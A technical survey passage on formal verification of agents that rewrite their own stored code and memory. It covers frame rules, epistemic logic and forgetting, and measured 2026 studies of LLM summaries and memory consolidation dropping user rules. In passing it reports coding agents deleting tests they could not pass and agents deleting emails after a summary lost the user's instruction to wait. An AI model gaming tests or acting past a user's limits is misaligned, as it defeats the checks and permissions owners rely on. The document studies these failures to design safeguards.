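Schwinghammer, Birkedal and colleagues (2011), in *Nested Hoare Triples and Frame Rules for Higher-Order Store*, provide a way to write such specifications. A higher-order store is memory that can contain code as well as data. In their language, a program can put a quoted command in a cell and later run it with `eval`. Earlier versions of their logic could describe a stored command only by giving its exact text, so any edit invalidated the description. The newer logic lets a Hoare triple appear inside an assertion:

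{1 ↦ –} [1] := ‘[10] := 0’ {1 ↦ {10 ↦ –} · {10 ↦ 0}}

The command stores the code "[10] := 0" in cell 1 without running it. The dot in the postcondition stands for whatever code is in cell 1. The postcondition guarantees that running that code will set cell 10 to 0. This guarantee would also hold if the stored code first set cell 10 to 5 and then to 0.

Stored code may also run the contents of its own cell, which Schwinghammer and colleagues call recursion through the store. Their example is an iterator in a cell `it`. It reads a counter in cell `c` and stops if the counter is 0. Otherwise it runs the code in cell `f`, lowers the counter by 1 and runs the code in `it` again. Write F for `f` ↦ {emp} · {emp}, which means that the code in `f` needs no memory of its own. The iterator's specification R is then

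R = `it` ↦ {`c` ↦ – ∗ F ∗ R} · {`c` ↦ 0 ∗ F ∗ R}.

R appears in its own definition because the iterator works only if the cell `it` contains code that meets R whenever the iterator calls it. Schwinghammer and colleagues prove that definitions of this form have exactly one solution. Their rule for `eval` requires the cell to contain code that meets the specification, but not any particular code. The contents of `it` may therefore change between calls, provided the new code also meets R.

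The logic does not prove termination. If the counter starts at −1, the iterator counts down forever, and the specification is still true. The language also has no parallel commands, so these results apply directly to D and C only if D and C take turns.

### A frame rule that makes bad code look safe

The ordinary frame rule adds untouched memory to the precondition and postcondition of a triple. When those conditions contain other triples, there is a choice about whether to add the memory to them too. A shallow frame rule changes only the outer triple, while a deep frame rule also adds the same invariant to every nested triple. The deep rule is useful when, for example, the code in `f` turns out to need a cell of its own, because the proof of the iterator doesn't have to be redone.

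Each kind of rule, shallow or deep, can be stated as an inference rule or as an axiom. An inference rule applies only to triples already proved. An axiom states that one triple implies another, so it also applies to triples inside an assertion. The shallow rule is sound in both forms, but the deep rule is sound only as an inference rule. As an axiom, it lets a proof add an invariant to some nested triples and omit it from others, which is unsound.

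The counterexample uses the command "free(−1)", which always faults because −1 is not an address. Suppose cell 2 should contain code that needs only cell 1, so its specification is {1 ↦ –} · {1 ↦ –}. Adding cell 1 as an invariant changes the precondition to 1 ↦ – ∗ 1 ↦ –, which is always false. Every command, including "free(−1)", satisfies a triple with a false precondition. A program then copies the contents of cell 2 into cell 3 and runs them. By applying the axiom selectively, one can prove that "free(−1)" is allowed in cell 2 and that cell 3 contains code with the original, useful specification. The logic would therefore certify a program that crashes. Schwinghammer and colleagues call this "laundering". The derivation depends on a recursively defined assertion.

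Even the sound deep rule requires a restricted logic. In classical logic, which lets one prove a statement by refuting its negation, the rule yields the false triple {true} skip {false} (skip is the command that does nothing). Schwinghammer and colleagues therefore use intuitionistic logic, which does not allow that step in general. Anyone designing a proof system for an agent's stored procedures would face the same hazard, since agents copy procedures from one cell to another and the conditions on their use may change.

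### Code that replaces itself

*Specification patterns and proofs for recursion through the store* (Charlton and Reus, 2011) applies this approach to a larger program, which evaluates arithmetic expressions stored as trees. Each operator, such as addition, is a separate module that the program can load while it runs. One module, OSCILLATE, evaluates the left branch of an expression and then overwrites itself with code that evaluates the right branch. When the new code runs, it restores the original.

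The module's behaviour changes on every call, but the specification still holds because it requires only memory safety, which means the code never accesses memory it should not. Requiring OSCILLATE to return the value of the left branch would rule out the replacement. The specification lets modules add or update code but not delete it, since other parts of the program may still point to it.

Charlton and Reus warn that a shared specification is sometimes too weak. Code may have a public specification for its callers and a stronger private one that its owner depends on. An update from outside might preserve only the public one, so the owner has to forbid such updates. In an agent, C might replace a search procedure with one that still returns valid suppliers but no longer lists the cheapest first. If D's proof depends on that order, C has to preserve it too.

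The Crowfoot verifier automates much of this work. Charlton and Reus used it to verify a version of the expression program and the correctness of module updates at run time. It applies the shallow frame rule automatically, while the user indicates where to apply the deep one. *Symbolic execution proofs for higher order store programs* (Reus, Charlton and Horsfall, 2015) describes in full a semi-automated verifier for such programs and includes a proof that its reasoning rules are sound.

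### A payment function and a note

These methods also apply to an agent's stored code if the code has a formal semantics (an exact definition of what each command does) and every replacement must meet a stated specification. For example, a purchasing agent might keep a payment function in `buy`, and its owner might want each call to spend at most 200.

The proof uses a ghost cell, `left`, for the amount that the current call may still spend. Paying an amount *a* has the triple

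{`left` ↦ *m* ∧ 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *m*} pay *a* {`left` ↦ *m* − *a*},

and any attempt to pay more than `left` counts as a fault. The specification of the stored function, for every requested price *p*, is

`buy` ↦ {`left` ↦ 200} · (*p*) {`left` ↦ –}.

The limit is in the precondition because a postcondition would not rule out a function that kept paying forever. With the limit there, such a function would eventually fault, so it cannot meet this specification.

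Suppose the function is "if 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 200, pay *p*; otherwise do nothing". In the first case, the test supplies the precondition for the payment. In the second, `left` stays at 200. The specification therefore holds for every *p*, including one that a model chose for a bad reason. C may later want to replace the function:

| Replacement | Meets the specification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same test, then pay *p* in two halves | yes | The halves add up to *p* |
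| Never pay | yes | Nothing is spent |
| Make the same test, then pay *p* and a 10% tip | no | A price of 200 costs 220 |
| Pay 1 repeatedly without stopping | no | Payment 201 exceeds the limit |

If `buy` can be replaced only by code with a proof that it meets the specification, the specification is an invariant of the store, and D can rely on it without knowing which version it will run. The result does not limit the number of calls to `buy`, and it holds only if every payment goes through `buy`.

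Now suppose `buy` instead contains a note saying "keep orders small". Replacing "small" with "at most 200" makes the goal precise but does not prove that the agent will meet it. To run a note, the software puts it in the model's context and carries out the actions the model outputs. Those actions depend on the model, on everything else in the context and often on random sampling. No known semantics lets us derive a useful bound on them from the note's wording.

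A cautious proof could assume that the model may produce any output after reading any note. This assumption is sound, but if the model can pay directly, the triple is then false whether the note is "keep orders small" or "never pay anything". This logic therefore can't be used to distinguish a careful rewrite of a note from a reckless one. Assuming that the model obeys the note would make the triple provable, but it would also assume the behaviour that the proof was meant to establish.

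An agent can use the two kinds of cell together. If the model can pay only by calling the proved function, the note may affect how well the agent shops, but each call still spends at most 200.

### Skills that combine code and text

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) rates agent skills written in natural language as impossible to verify before execution, while skills written as executable code permit static analysis, which examines code without running it. Structured formats such as JSON fall in between. Software can check their parameter types in advance, but these formats cannot express arbitrary procedures.

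The work closest to the payment function is *SEVerA* (2026), a framework for agents that improve themselves by generating new programs. Every generated program must satisfy Hoare-style preconditions and postconditions for all valid inputs, not just test cases. *SEVerA* argues that evaluating agents only on examples has led to failures such as coding agents deleting tests they could not pass. The framework's guarantee still depends on someone writing the right conditions.

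For skills written partly in prose, recent systems try to recover a specification from the text. *SkillSpec* (2026) uses language models to infer Hoare-style specifications of what a skill should do and what it actually does. On real skills, its reasoning about code was consistently reliable, and its main difficulty was interpreting vague instructions. The inferred specifications can expose mistakes, but the paper leaves formal verification to future work.

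*Skill-V* (2026) pairs a description of each skill with an executable rubric that tests when and how the skill should apply. The rubric lets the agent discover that a skill no longer fits its experience, and the system numbers each revision. A passed test is a weaker guarantee than a triple because it covers only the cases tried. The agent may also follow a skill that has no rubric yet.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) starts from a scheme that gives each skill a verification level. While a skill is unverified, a person must approve every irreversible action. The highest level requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within its declared capabilities. The paper therefore has to address what "behaviour" means when the skill is fixed text but the model reading it is not deterministic.

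A proof about a skill's script doesn't cover the rest of the skill. Suppose a skill includes a proved script that checks invoices for fraud, and C shortens the skill's description from "use before every payment" to "checks invoices". The script and its proof are unchanged, but the agent uses the description to decide whether to load the skill, so it may now pay an invoice without running the check.

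## Stating guarantees about what the agent knows

If the agent pays an invoice without a fraud check and the invoice turns out to be genuine, the payment does no harm, but only by luck. An owner who doesn't want to depend on luck might ask for a safety property about knowledge, namely that the agent pays only if it knows the order is authorised.

### Knowledge, belief and stored text

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) treats a system as a set of possible runs. At each moment of a run, every agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. Two moments are indistinguishable to agent A if A has the same local state in both. The formula K_A φ, read "A knows φ", is true at a moment if φ is true at every moment, in any run, that A cannot distinguish from it. A cannot distinguish a moment from itself, so anything A knows is true.

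In the purchasing example, the local state of the deliberation, D, consists of the text in the model's context and the values the software keeps for D, such as its copy of the limit, *x*. The memory store can contain a fact that D does not know:

- The text may be false. If the owner has cut the limit to 200 and `limit` still contains 500, D cannot know that the limit is 500.
- The text may be true but unreliable. Suppose the consolidation, C, sometimes writes "order approved" when the owner has approved nothing. D then has the same local state whether or not the approval is real, so it doesn't know that the owner approved the order.
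- The text may be true and reliable, but a search may fail to load it into D's context.

D can also know something that isn't written in any cell. If the payment tool refuses every payment above the owner's limit, a receipt is enough for D to know that the payment was within the limit.

Fagin and colleagues work out when stored text amounts to knowledge. Their knowledge base receives facts about an outside world and knows exactly what follows logically from those facts. The result assumes, among other things, that every fact is true, that the world does not change, and that no fact concerns the knowledge base itself. The last assumption is needed because storing such a fact can make it false. For example, "The supplier has moved and the agent doesn't know it" may be true until the agent reads it.

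An agent's belief can be false, because the situations the agent considers possible need not include the actual one. After C shortens "500, or 1,000 with approval" to "1,000", D may believe that it can spend 1,000. A guarantee that D pays only for orders it believes the owner has authorised would permit this overspending.

Under the definition of knowledge, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however much reasoning is needed to derive it. Fagin and colleagues stress that an outside analyst ascribes this knowledge to the agent, whether or not the agent can compute it. A language model may therefore "know" a fact, because the relevant note is in its context, and still overlook it.

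But good reasoning cannot replace missing knowledge. If D does not know that an order is authorised, it could have the same local state in a situation where the order is unauthorised. If D's decision depends only on its local state, and D may pay in one of these situations, it may pay in the other. A proof that every payment is authorised in every run therefore also shows that such an agent pays only when it knows the order is authorised. So this ordinary safety property also determines what information the agent's memory must preserve.

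### Knowledge between an agent's own steps

*Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Nemati and Dam, 2025) combines the knowledge operator with operators about the past, for programs whose threads share memory. A thread observes its position in its code and its local variables, which store the values it reads from shared cells. Its history consists of its initial observation, one observation after each of its own steps, and its current observation. A thread cannot distinguish two moments if it has the same history at both. Its history stays the same while other threads act, because they cannot change its local variables.

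The formula Prev_A φ means that φ was true just after A's most recent step. As in rely-guarantee reasoning, φ is stable for A if no step by another thread can falsify it. Two principles follow:

- If φ was true after A's last step and φ is stable, φ is true now.
- If A knew φ after its last step, A still knows φ now.

Nemati and Dam combine these into a rule that a fact φ is true now if A knew it at its last step and φ has been stable since. Under their definitions, the stability condition is redundant, because A cannot distinguish the moment just after its step from any later moment before its next step. If A knew φ just after its step, φ must therefore be true at every moment until the next one.

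Showing that A knows φ at all already requires stability. Nemati and Dam give the example of a thread that has just set a shared flag to 1. If other threads can change the flag, the thread does not know that it is 1, because one of them may already have changed it.

Similarly, when D reads 500 from `limit`, it knows the cell contained 500 at that moment. If the owner may lower the limit at any time, D does not know that an order for 450 is still authorised, even in a run where the owner never changes it. A rule requiring D to know this before paying would therefore prevent it from relying on an earlier read. With the atomic check at payment, D doesn't need to know beforehand, and once the tool has paid, D knows the order was authorised when the payment was made.

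### Peterson's algorithm

Knowledge of a past moment also appears in Nemati and Dam's main example, Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm. It prevents two threads, *i* and *j*, from being in their critical sections (stretches of code that only one thread may execute at a time) together. Thread *i* does the following, and *j* does the same with the names exchanged:

1. Set its own flag to 1.
2. Set the shared variable `victim` to *i*.
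3. Wait as long as *j*'s flag is 1 and `victim` is *i*.
4. Execute the critical section, then set its own flag to 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose both threads are in their critical sections and *i* entered last.

- Just before *i* entered, *j*'s flag was 1, because *j* was in its critical section and only *j* writes that flag.
- Thread *i* knows that its waiting condition was false just before it entered, because it had to read a value that made the condition false.
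- `victim` was therefore *j* at that moment. Since *i* had set it to *i* before waiting, *j* must have changed it afterwards.
- When *j* made that change, *i*'s flag was 1 and `victim` was *j*, so *j* had to wait. Neither value changed before *i* entered, so *j* was still waiting, which contradicts the assumption that it was in its critical section.

Knowledge appears only in the second step, where the proof uses only the fact that whatever *i* knows is true. A conventional proof could establish that fact without a knowledge operator. The logic is useful because it can also state properties about knowledge, such as the corollary that a thread in its critical section knows the other thread is not in its own.

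Nemati and Dam also express rely-guarantee reasoning in this logic. A's guarantee becomes a formula about every step A takes, and its rely becomes a formula about every step A does not take. The composition rule becomes a theorem that the whole program preserves an invariant if the threads' conditions are compatible in the usual way and each thread's own steps preserve the invariant under those conditions.

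The analysis includes only runs in which all the threads obey their guarantees, so every thread automatically knows that the others obey them. This is risky for an agent whose consolidation step calls a language model. If the analysis leaves out every run in which C raises `limit`, D "knows" that C never raises it, whatever the model might write. The alternative is to keep those runs and state explicitly that D knows its rely condition holds, an assumption that someone then has to justify.

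The logic allows at most one access to shared memory in each step, so it does not yet cover operations that read and write atomically, which the payment check may need. Nemati and Dam have mechanised part of the basic logic in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant, but not the composition theorem.

### Turning knowledge into an ordinary formula

Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, check knowledge properties automatically. In their logic, each variable has a set of agents who can observe it, and □_P α means that α holds after every run of program P. The order of the operators matters:

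- K_D □_P α means that D knows, before P runs, that α will hold afterwards.
- □_P K_D α means that D will know α once P has run.

An earlier logic of this kind could express only the second. Belardinelli and colleagues also allow statements about what one agent knows about what another knows, and programs that test what an agent knows.

The method translates each formula into first-order logic, which has no operators for knowledge or programs. It removes the program by computing the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the starting state that ensures α holds afterwards. It removes K_D by requiring the formula to hold for every possible value of the variables D cannot observe. An SMT solver, which decides whether such formulas can be satisfied, then checks the result.

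In the purchasing example, D observes its copy of the limit, *x*, and the price, *p*, but not `auth`. Suppose that `auth` is fixed and that *x* ≤ `auth` holds in every possible state. Then K_D(*p* ≤ `auth`) becomes

∀`auth` (*x* ≤ `auth` → *p* ≤ `auth`).

This is equivalent to *p* ≤ *x*, because if *p* were greater than *x*, `auth` could equal *x* and the order would be over the limit. Ordinary code can therefore check the rule "pay only if you know the order is authorised" by comparing *p* with *x*.

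Belardinelli and colleagues test the method on a protocol in which diners learn whether one of them paid for dinner, but not who. With 200 diners, the solver took 0.30 seconds to check that a diner knows in advance that the protocol will give the right answer. It is harder to check that a diner who did not pay learns whether anybody at the table paid, but not who. The solver took 31 seconds to check this with 50 diners and exceeded the ten-minute limit with 100.

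The programming language has no loops or parallel threads, so it can represent a single pass of an agent but not interference between D and C. It also assumes that every agent can see which option a program takes, so D could always tell which of several possible edits C had made.

### Forgetting a fact that is still true

Both logics assume perfect recall, meaning that an agent's information always includes everything it has observed. Nemati and Dam build this in by comparing whole histories, and Belardinelli and colleagues by saving the old value whenever a program overwrites a variable. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, give an equivalent description: if an agent considers a run possible now, it must have considered that run possible at every earlier time. They note that perfect recall generally requires an unlimited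 number of local states. But an agent has a limited context, and consolidation deliberately deletes information.

Suppose the owner approves exactly one of two pending orders, 17 or 18, and the system accurately records which. C condenses the notes overnight, and D starts the next morning with only the condensed notes. Let φ be "the owner approved order 17".

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order the owner approves | 17 | 18 |
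| Note before consolidation | "The owner approved order 17" | "The owner approved order 18" |
| Does D know φ before consolidation? | yes | no |
| Note after consolidation | "The owner approved one order" | "The owner approved one order" |
| Is φ true after consolidation? | yes | no |
| Does D know φ after consolidation? | no | no |

In run 1, φ stays true and the summary is accurate, but D no longer knows φ because the same summary occurs in run 2. If C had written the wrong order number, D might have acquired a false belief instead.

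With perfect recall, D would still know φ in run 1, because its history would include the original note. A proof could then use a rule that allows D to pay for order 17 in run 1 and forbids it in run 2. No real agent that starts from the summary can follow that rule, because it has the same information in both runs. If it may pay in run 1, it may also pay in run 2, where the owner never approved the payment.

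### Reasoning without perfect recall

The simplest change is to compare current local states instead of histories. Fagin and colleagues' basic definition already does this, and they regard being able to model forgetting as a feature of their framework. With this change, the principle that A still knows what it knew at its last step needs an extra condition, because C can rewrite the text that makes up D's local state. After consolidation, D knows φ only if φ is true in every situation where D could have that same summary.

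A proof must therefore consider every run that could produce the summary. If C's output is unrestricted, C could write the same summary from any set of notes, so D cannot learn from the summary which order the owner approved. If the approval is in a cell that C cannot write to, and the software loads that cell by address, D still knows φ.

Comparing only current states assumes the agent has forgotten everything outside its local state, while perfect recall assumes it forgets nothing. An agent that keeps some records intact and summarises others needs an approach between these two, which Belardinelli and colleagues leave to future work. Fagin and colleagues suggest first analysing a system with perfect recall, then asking how much the agent can forget without invalidating the analysis. For the purchasing agent with a fixed limit, the test *p* ≤ *x* needs only two values, so C can condense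 everything else without affecting the test.

A program that contains tests such as "if K_D φ, pay" is a knowledge-based program. A computer cannot run it directly, because the truth of K_D φ depends on all the possible runs as well as D's local state. Someone has to replace each knowledge test with an ordinary test on the local state that gives the same answer. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) does this using history variables, which save information about the past that the tests need. In the example above, a separate record of the approved order number would be a history variable.

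Finding the right test can be difficult because the possible runs depend on the program, which in turn depends on what the agent knows in those runs. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves forward along a track and remembers only its current sensor reading, which may be wrong by one position in either direction. Its program is "halt if you know you are at position 2, 3 or 4". Two different ordinary programs implement it:

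- **Halt if the reading is 3.** The robot is then certainly at 2, 3 or 4. But the reading may never be 3, so the robot can pass through the region without stopping.
- **Halt if the reading is 3, 4 or 5.** The robot always stops by position 4, where every possible reading is 3, 4 or 5. A reading of 5 therefore means that it is at 4, because it never gets any further.

A reading of 5 gives the robot knowledge only under the second program. Similarly, if D pays only for approved orders, the note "paid order 17" lets D know that the owner approved that order. If someone relaxes D's payment rule, the same unedited note no longer gives D that knowledge.

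Some knowledge-based programs have no implementation, such as "set the bit to 1 if you know it will never be 1". Fagin and colleagues prove that a program has exactly one implementation if its tests do not refer to other times, every agent can always tell the time, and the set of runs meets a technical condition. The robot's program has only one if the robot also has a clock. If agents have perfect recall, some programs have no implementation with a finite number of states, according to *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013).

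### Logics of forgetting and of separate resources

Dynamic epistemic logic represents new information as an event that changes which situations an agent considers possible. In the standard form of the logic, events can only eliminate possibilities, so the logic cannot represent an agent losing a belief about the world. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) adds an operation that restores possibilities. If an agent believes φ and hears that φ might be false, the operation adds situations where φ is false to those she considers possible. (This paper is by Gaia Belardinelli, while Francesco Belardinelli worked on the program logic above.)

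For consolidation, this requires knowing which facts a summary has lost. A language model's summary is plain text with no list of those facts, and what was lost can be ambiguous even in simple cases. Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2015), in *Forgetting complex propositions*, point out that an agent who forgets whether a compound statement is true must also lose information about its parts. There may be several minimal ways to do so, and their logic considers all of them. For example, an agent that forgets whether "the owner approved the supplier and the price" is true might forget about the supplier, the price or both.

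Researchers have also combined knowledge operators with separation logic. *A Substructural Epistemic Resource Logic* (2019) makes each knowledge operator depend on the agent's local resources, which suggests a way to express "D knows φ from these cells". But the resources in such logics can be things other than memory cells. They are possible worlds in *A public announcement separation logic* (2019) and histories in *A separation logic with histories of epistemic actions as resources* (van Ditmarsch, Galmiche and Gawek, 2023). Splitting and joining these histories in a proof lets researchers reason about what was true in the past.

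Nobody appears to have applied these logics to an agent's notes, but knowledge has a property resembling the frame rule. Suppose D knows from the cells in its context that the owner approved order 17. For a fixed set of possible runs, loading more cells can only help D tell situations apart, so it still knows this. D can lose that knowledge if the new text pushes the approval out of its context, just as C's notes about the supplier's products pushed out `rule`.

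## Rewriting by language models: measured damage and probabilistic guarantees

The deliberation, D, depends on the consolidation, C, never raising `limit`, and a prompt cannot guarantee that. But researchers can measure how often models preserve what they rewrite, and several studies from 2026 that did so found substantial losses.

### Rules that summaries drop

In a test from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary and told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The rule appeared in 25 of 100 summaries. No agent had deleted an email before its conversation was summarised, but 30 did afterwards, and in 28 of those sessions the summary had omitted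 the rule. When the user's next message restated the rule, 13 agents still deleted emails.

On that study's wider set of tasks, summarisers kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a much higher figure for real coding sessions. It took 269 constraints from 44 sessions, and a model judged that the next summary kept about 81% of them. Summaries lost 6.2% of the constraints on what to build, but 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature request from the code it has already written, but that code does not record which folders the user told the agent not to touch.

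The preservation rate depends on the task and the kind of rule, and it is lower for prohibitions than for most other rules, so an engineer has no single rate to use in a proof.

Consolidating stored memories causes a similar loss. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions on how to use it. C did this when it shortened "500, or 1,000 with approval" to "1,000". Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

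### Lessons that get worse with repeated updates

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied how consolidation affects an agent's knowledge of its tasks. Models turned records of past tasks into short written lessons and updated the lessons as new records arrived. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in text-based simulations, shopping on a simulated website, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to use a few examples to infer a rule for transforming a grid.

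The lessons often helped at first and then became less useful. On the shopping site, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, no better than with no memory.

One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available, and after ten rounds it solved about half of them. Part of that drop may be luck, since the test included only puzzles the model had already solved. Ten repeat runs give a fairer measure. On 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory, average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. On the original 19, accuracy was 70.0% with lessons written in one pass over all the records and 55.8% with lessons updated one puzzle at a time. Both methods used the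 same records, so the difference came from how the model processed them.

Stronger models also declined when a coding agent managed its own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, keeping some of the benefit. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten percentage points below its level without memory.

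A stream of updates can do damage in three ways. The first compression of a record may lose information, earlier lessons may mislead the model as it writes new ones, and editing old lessons in place may erode them. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted what it could see and change. These are its scores after 400 steps with one puzzle per update:

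| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Deletion without rewriting helped. At the end of the stream, adding and deleting beat adding alone in all four settings tested.

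Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single component, but these figures only weakly support that claim. Banning rewriting recovered 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first and last rows, and the first row's score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs. Hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20 points. The remaining 6.6 points were lost in the first compression. When each update covered eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons lowered accuracy instead.

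All these scores measure success at tasks, and an agent can lose a safety rule without its score falling. An agent that forgets to ask before paying new suppliers may even complete more purchases. Deleting a misleading lesson about puzzles raises the score, while deleting a prohibition removes the protection. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a rule is to survive. However, models also stripped out the conditions under which a lesson applied, which would harm rules too.

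An automated search for better prompts partly compensated for a degraded memory, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found included an instruction to treat a stored strategy "only as a tentative hint". That instruction would be dangerous if the agent also applied it to rules, such as an owner's spending limit.

### Facts that drift

Rewriting can also change what the memory records about the world. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that models had written from long conversations. About a fifth lacked support even after a search of the earlier conversation. In one case, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was actively building it. The same kind of error could turn "the owner is considering a limit of 1,000" into "the owner has raised the limit to 1,000".

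Liu and Zhao also followed memories through four rounds of consolidation. They counted how often consolidation changed the time of an event in a memory, and how often it changed the event's status as planned, uncertain or real. In a separate experiment, they gave models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and asked questions whose answers depended on that memory. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the failure rate was than with the correct memory.

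| Model | Wrong time, first write to round 4 | Wrong status, first write to round 4 | Distorted memory | Missing memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% to 69.7% | 15.8% to 78.1% | +93.0 | +99.5 |
| Qwen | 7.0% to 91.1% | 12.0% to 92.6% | +83.8 | +92.8 |
| Llama | not reported | not reported | +92.2 | +94.9 |

The drift figures are observational, and the set of memories and the settings of the models that wrote them also changed between rounds, so the figures don't give a failure rate per rewrite. The second experiment isolates the effect of one bad memory, but its questions were chosen to depend on that memory. It shows how heavily the models relied on a stored fact but can't be used to estimate how often they would fail in use. It also didn't let an agent act, notice the error and correct it. Both experiments used facts from conversations, so neither measured whether safety rules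 survive or whether agents obey them.

Having a second model check each memory before storing it does not provide the missing guarantee. The three models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. More detailed checks could also lead a checker to reject valid memories. When Gemma had to confirm four extra statements, all of them true, its acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

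A memory system also has to accept changes the owner really makes. A system that resisted every change would preserve rules perfectly, but it would also keep the old limit after the owner cut it to 200. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, tested six systems on 56 short scenarios. Error rates ranged from 11.6% to 45.5% when the system should have kept an old memory despite weak or unreliable new information, and from 8.9% to 71.4% when it should have accepted a valid update.

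### A guarantee that holds with probability 0.99

A weaker contract could require C to keep its guarantee with at least a stated probability. Lamport's induction would no longer show that the invariant holds in every reachable state, because each step adds some risk and the total risk depends on the number of steps.

Suppose each rewrite preserves a rule with probability 0.99, the rewrites are independent, and nothing restores a lost rule. The probability that the rule survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability of survival drops below one half at the 69th rewrite. An agent that consolidates its memory every night reaches 100 rewrites in a little over three months. For the rule to have a 99% chance of surviving all 100, each rewrite would have to preserve it with a probability of about 0.9999.

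Some measured rates are much lower than 0.99. If a prohibition survived each summary with probability 0.63, as in the coding sessions, and the summaries were independent, only about 10% of prohibitions would survive five summaries. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 edits. The damage came from a few severe errors rather than a steady loss of 1.4% per edit, which would give the same total, so the average does not reliably predict the damage to any one sentence.

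Independence is also doubtful, because each summary is the input to the next. Without it, the figure of 0.99 leaves the result almost completely open:

| What is known about C | Chance that the rule survives 100 rewrites |
|---|---|
| Each rewrite preserves it with probability 0.99, independently | 0.37 |
| Each rewrite preserves it with probability 0.99, and nothing is known about dependence | anywhere from 0 to 0.99 |
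| Each rewrite preserves it with probability at least 0.99, given that it has survived so far | at least 0.37 |
| C cannot write to the rule's cell | 1 |

Both extremes in the second row are possible. Suppose exactly one of the 100 rewrites, chosen at random, drops the rule. Each rewrite then preserves the rule with probability 0.99, but the rule never survives all 100. Now suppose C has a 1% chance of having a faulty prompt that makes it always drop the rule, and otherwise always keeps it. Each rewrite again preserves the rule with probability 0.99, but the rule survives all 100 with probability 0.99.

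The third row uses the chain rule of probability. A rule's chance of surviving every rewrite is its chance of surviving the first, times its chance of surviving the second given that it survived the first, and so on. If every factor is at least 0.99, the product is at least 0.37, even if the rewrites are not independent. But to justify those factors, a tester has to measure C on rules that have already been through many rewrites. A rule that earlier summaries have shortened to a vague phrase may be easier to lose than the owner's original sentence.

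Making the model deterministic, as Khan assumes it is, would not solve the problem, because the model could then drop the same rule every time it was given the same notes. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that uses statistical tests to decide whether to accept changes to itself, because each test has some chance of passing a bad change.

The last row holds for any number of rewrites and any model, as long as the software correctly blocks C from writing to the cell. This protects the rule's text but not its influence on D. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes an intermediate method, in which a classifier picks out the rules in an agent's instructions and the software copies them unchanged into every summary. A rule is lost only if the classifier misses it or the protected text outgrows the available space. If the classifier ran once and missed 5% of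 rules, the other 95% would survive any number of summaries that had room for them. Ordinary summarisers lost more rules with each round, whichever model family wrote the summaries.

### The frame rule for programs that make random choices

Probabilistic separation logic extends separation logic to programs that make random choices, such as cryptographic protocols. Here P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold in statistically independent parts of memory, so knowing the values in one part reveals nothing about the other. The frame rule still derives {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} from {P} C {Q}, but the conclusion now also means that the results described by Q are independent of the variables in R.

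The original version of this rule had three conditions, as Jereb and Simpson (2025) recount in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*:

- C does not modify any variable that R mentions.
- Q mentions only variables that C may read before writing, variables that C always writes before reading, and a further set chosen by the person writing the proof.
- P guarantees that the chosen variables, and those that C may read before writing, have defined values.

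Jereb and Simpson need only the first condition. They replace the other two with ordinary separation logic's requirement that C never faults from a memory satisfying P, where reading a variable that has no value counts as a fault. From this they prove relative tightness, which means that, given the starting values of the variables in P, the final values of the variables in Q are independent of the rest of the starting memory.

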